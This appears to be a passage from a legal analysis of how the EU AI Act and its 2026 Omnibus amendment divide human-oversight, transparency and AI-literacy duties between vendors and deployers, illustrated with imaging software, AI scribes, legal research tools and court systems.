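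Article 13 requires much less disclosure about data flow. It does not require the vendor to list the companies that receive the X-rays or to state how long each one keeps them. Those matters fall mainly under EU data protection law. Where that law requires the hospital to assess the risks to patients' data, the hospital must use the vendor's instructions to do so.

Article 14 concerns the product itself. The vendor must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the vendor must enable the person in charge of oversight to:

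1. understand what the software can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the software, or override its output
5. stop it safely.

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 also calls for understanding a tool's capabilities and limitations, but it places that duty on the lawyer, while Article 14 requires the vendor to supply a product that a suitable person can understand.

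Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight of the software to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The hospital must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the software and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the software puts patients at risk even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using the software and inform the vendor and the authorities.

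The vendor and the hospital depend on each other. The hospital cannot train radiologists to look for small tumours behind the collarbone unless the vendor discloses that its software often misses them there, and the disclosure does not help radiologists if the hospital ignores it.

The Act does not set a minimum time for checking each image, and it lets hospitals organise their own resources. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but until a court or regulator reads it that way, a hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist and give her too many scans to check properly.

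### What the Omnibus changed about training

Article 4 is broader than the other three because it covers all AI systems, including scribes and research assistants that are not high-risk. It has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required vendors and deploying organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

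The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened companies, especially smaller ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

A hospital that sends its doctors a short video about AI once a year could argue that it supports their AI literacy, even if most of them learn nothing from it. Under the old wording, it would have had to argue that it had done its best to make their knowledge sufficient. The old wording may not have achieved much either. By early 2026 it had been in force for almost a year, and most of Luxembourg's oncologists still had no formal training in AI. This is only weak evidence that employers were ignoring the law, since some of the oncologists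 may have been using chatbots on their own initiative, and people can learn without formal courses.

Under Article 4, a vendor must support the AI literacy only of its own staff and of people who operate AI on its behalf, who do not normally include its customers' doctors. The article also seems to require almost nothing of a lawyer who works alone, because she has no staff.

The Omnibus did not weaken Article 26, so a court that uses a high-risk AI system will still have to assign oversight to someone competent. A hospital that uses an ordinary AI scribe only has to support its doctors' learning.

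### Which tools are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of product safety law or because of its use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two conditions for the first route. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require an independent body to assess the product. The second route covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including some in hiring, credit scoring and the administration of justice.

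| Tool | High-risk? | Duties begin | What the vendor owes under Articles 13 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic imaging software | Usually yes | 2 August 2028 | Instructions and a design that people can oversee |
| AI scribe that only writes notes | Usually no | Never, unless its purpose changes | Nothing |
| Research assistant sold to lawyers | Usually no | Never, unless its purpose changes | Nothing |
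| System that helps a judge apply the law | Usually yes | 2 December 2027 | Instructions and a design that people can oversee |

Software that helps doctors diagnose disease from images is a medical device, and EU device law generally puts it in a class that needs an independent assessment, so it normally meets both conditions. However, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit some of the vendor's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already provides equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties. It cannot use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26.

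Depending on how the Commission uses this power, it may spare vendors duplicate paperwork or deprive radiologists of information they would otherwise have received. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* mentions continuing efforts to avoid regulating devices under several frameworks at once. The Omnibus has already gone further for machinery by moving most of the AI requirements into the machinery law.

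A scribe that only transcribes and summarises may not be a medical device. If its manufacturer registers it in the lowest class of device, no independent body normally has to assess it, so it still does not meet the second condition for being high-risk. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is much more likely to be high-risk.

A scribe that can invent an aspirin allergy is not high-risk if it is not part of a product that the listed safety laws cover. This is so even though the draft guidelines count incorrect output as a malfunction, and a component whose malfunction endangers health is a safety component. A hospital could therefore use a scribe that makes dangerous mistakes and have no right under Article 13 to know how often it makes them. A hospital with enough bargaining power could still ask for this information in its contract.

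An AI research assistant for lawyers is usually not high-risk under the Act, because the relevant entry in Annex III covers systems that judicial authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A lawyer who searches for precedents is doing similar research, but for her client. If her tool attaches an invented quotation to a real case, as happened in *Farris*, she is responsible under her professional rules, and the Act does not require the vendor to warn her that this can happen.

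General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because vendors often advertise them for legal research, recruitment and public-sector decisions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets the draft guidelines to mean that such a product counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the vendor has clearly excluded them in all the relevant documents, so a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough. On this reading, a general-purpose chatbot might need better instructions than a product made for lawyers, though most vendors would probably rather exclude the high-risk uses than write the instructions.

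### Systems used by courts

Of the four tools, a system that helps judges apply the law is the most clearly high-risk, but there are exceptions. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a later assessment. A system that sorts a case file by date would probably be exempt. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory under the draft guidelines, so one that proposed a defendant's sentence would not count. A system on the list that profiles people, for example by predicting from a defendant's history whether he will reoffend, is always high-risk.

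The vendor makes the first decision about whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the documentation. This is better than simple self-attestation because authorities have a document to check, but nobody has to check it before judges start using the system.

A court probably cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a judge approve every output. Approval by a person is not in itself one of the Act's exceptions, and Article 14 is written on the assumption that people will oversee high-risk systems. American law, by contrast, exempts some clinical software from device regulation partly because a clinician can review the basis of its recommendations.

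A court could also become a provider under the Act. If it used an ordinary chatbot to apply the law to real cases, it could count as having changed the chatbot's purpose, and it would then take on a provider's duties. These include writing instructions on the accuracy of a product it had not built. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by telling the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

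### Products already on the market

Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, such as those for courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the listed safety laws, such as imaging software.

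Many products will not have to comply even then. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A private clinic could therefore buy imaging software in 2029 that comes with none of the information Article 13 requires. This exception may matter less for AI than for lifts or toys, because vendors update software often. But it also gives vendors a reason to keep changes small, or to describe them as small.

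Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. This should cover courts and may cover many public hospitals. Two radiologists in the same city could then have different information about the same old software, depending on who employs them.

### Whether Article 14 asks too much of people

Article 14 requires only that vendors enable people to remain *aware* of automation bias, and awareness may not prevent it. In experiments, doctors with 20 hours of training still followed faulty advice, and a radiologist may know that people rely too much on machines and still do so on her eightieth scan of the day. A vendor might try to meet the requirement with a warning on the screen, which would do little for patients if radiologists stopped noticing it.

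The Act seems to allow for the fact that one person's check may not be enough. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no such rule for radiologists or judges, although a missed tumour can do as much harm as a mistaken identification.

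Article 14 regulates the product as well as the person using it. It first requires the vendor to design a system that people can oversee effectively. If radiologists of ordinary ability cannot catch the system's errors under normal working conditions, the fault may lie in the design. The vendor could make errors easier to catch, for example by having the software hide its findings until the radiologist has recorded her own, or by making it easy to compare a marked area with an earlier scan.

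Article 9, on risk management, strengthens this reply. A vendor must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks that remain and provide information and, where appropriate, training. In doing so, it must consider the knowledge and experience it can expect users to have and where they are likely to use the system. A vendor that knows its customers read scans under time pressure should not assume that they will have time to study each one closely. It must also plan for foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes radiologists accepting results without looking at the image.

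This answers the claim that the Act relies only on people's vigilance, but it does not show that vendors will design better products. The vendor is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An independent body will usually review the vendor's work on imaging software, but the vendor of a court system generally assesses its own compliance. The European Parliament and Council note that, among the uses in Annex III, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems. A judge who wants to know whether anyone has tested her ability to spot the system's errors may therefore have to rely on what the vendor tells her.

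### How to test oversight

No technical standard or Commission guideline in force seems to explain how a vendor should test whether people can oversee its product. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk. Secure Privacy's article *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. These guidelines will not be binding. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of vendors and of organisations that deploy these systems.

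The Omnibus adds Article 26 to the subjects of those later guidelines, so they could explain what counts as competence, training and support. Lawmakers want the guidance ready in time for the new dates, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for guidelines on Article 26. It does set deadlines for some narrower guidance: 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with other product laws, and 2 September 2027 for guidance on how vendors should plan to monitor their products after sale.

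Article 9 already requires vendors to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Without waiting for a standard, vendors could include radiologists' detection rate and the share of correct results that radiologists change to wrong ones. The Omnibus makes such testing easier for medical devices by extending the Act's provisions for real-world testing to products covered by the listed safety laws. But the Act doesn't explicitly require vendors to measure how radiologists perform, so a vendor could measure only its software's accuracy.

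A hypothetical example shows why that would be a serious omission. Suppose the software misses 50 of 1,000 tumours, and the vendor considers the risk acceptable because it assumes radiologists will find 90% of those. Five patients would leave with an undetected tumour. If radiologists who rely on the software actually find 40%, 30 patients would. The accuracy figure in the instructions would be the same in both cases, so the hospital could not tell from it which to expect.
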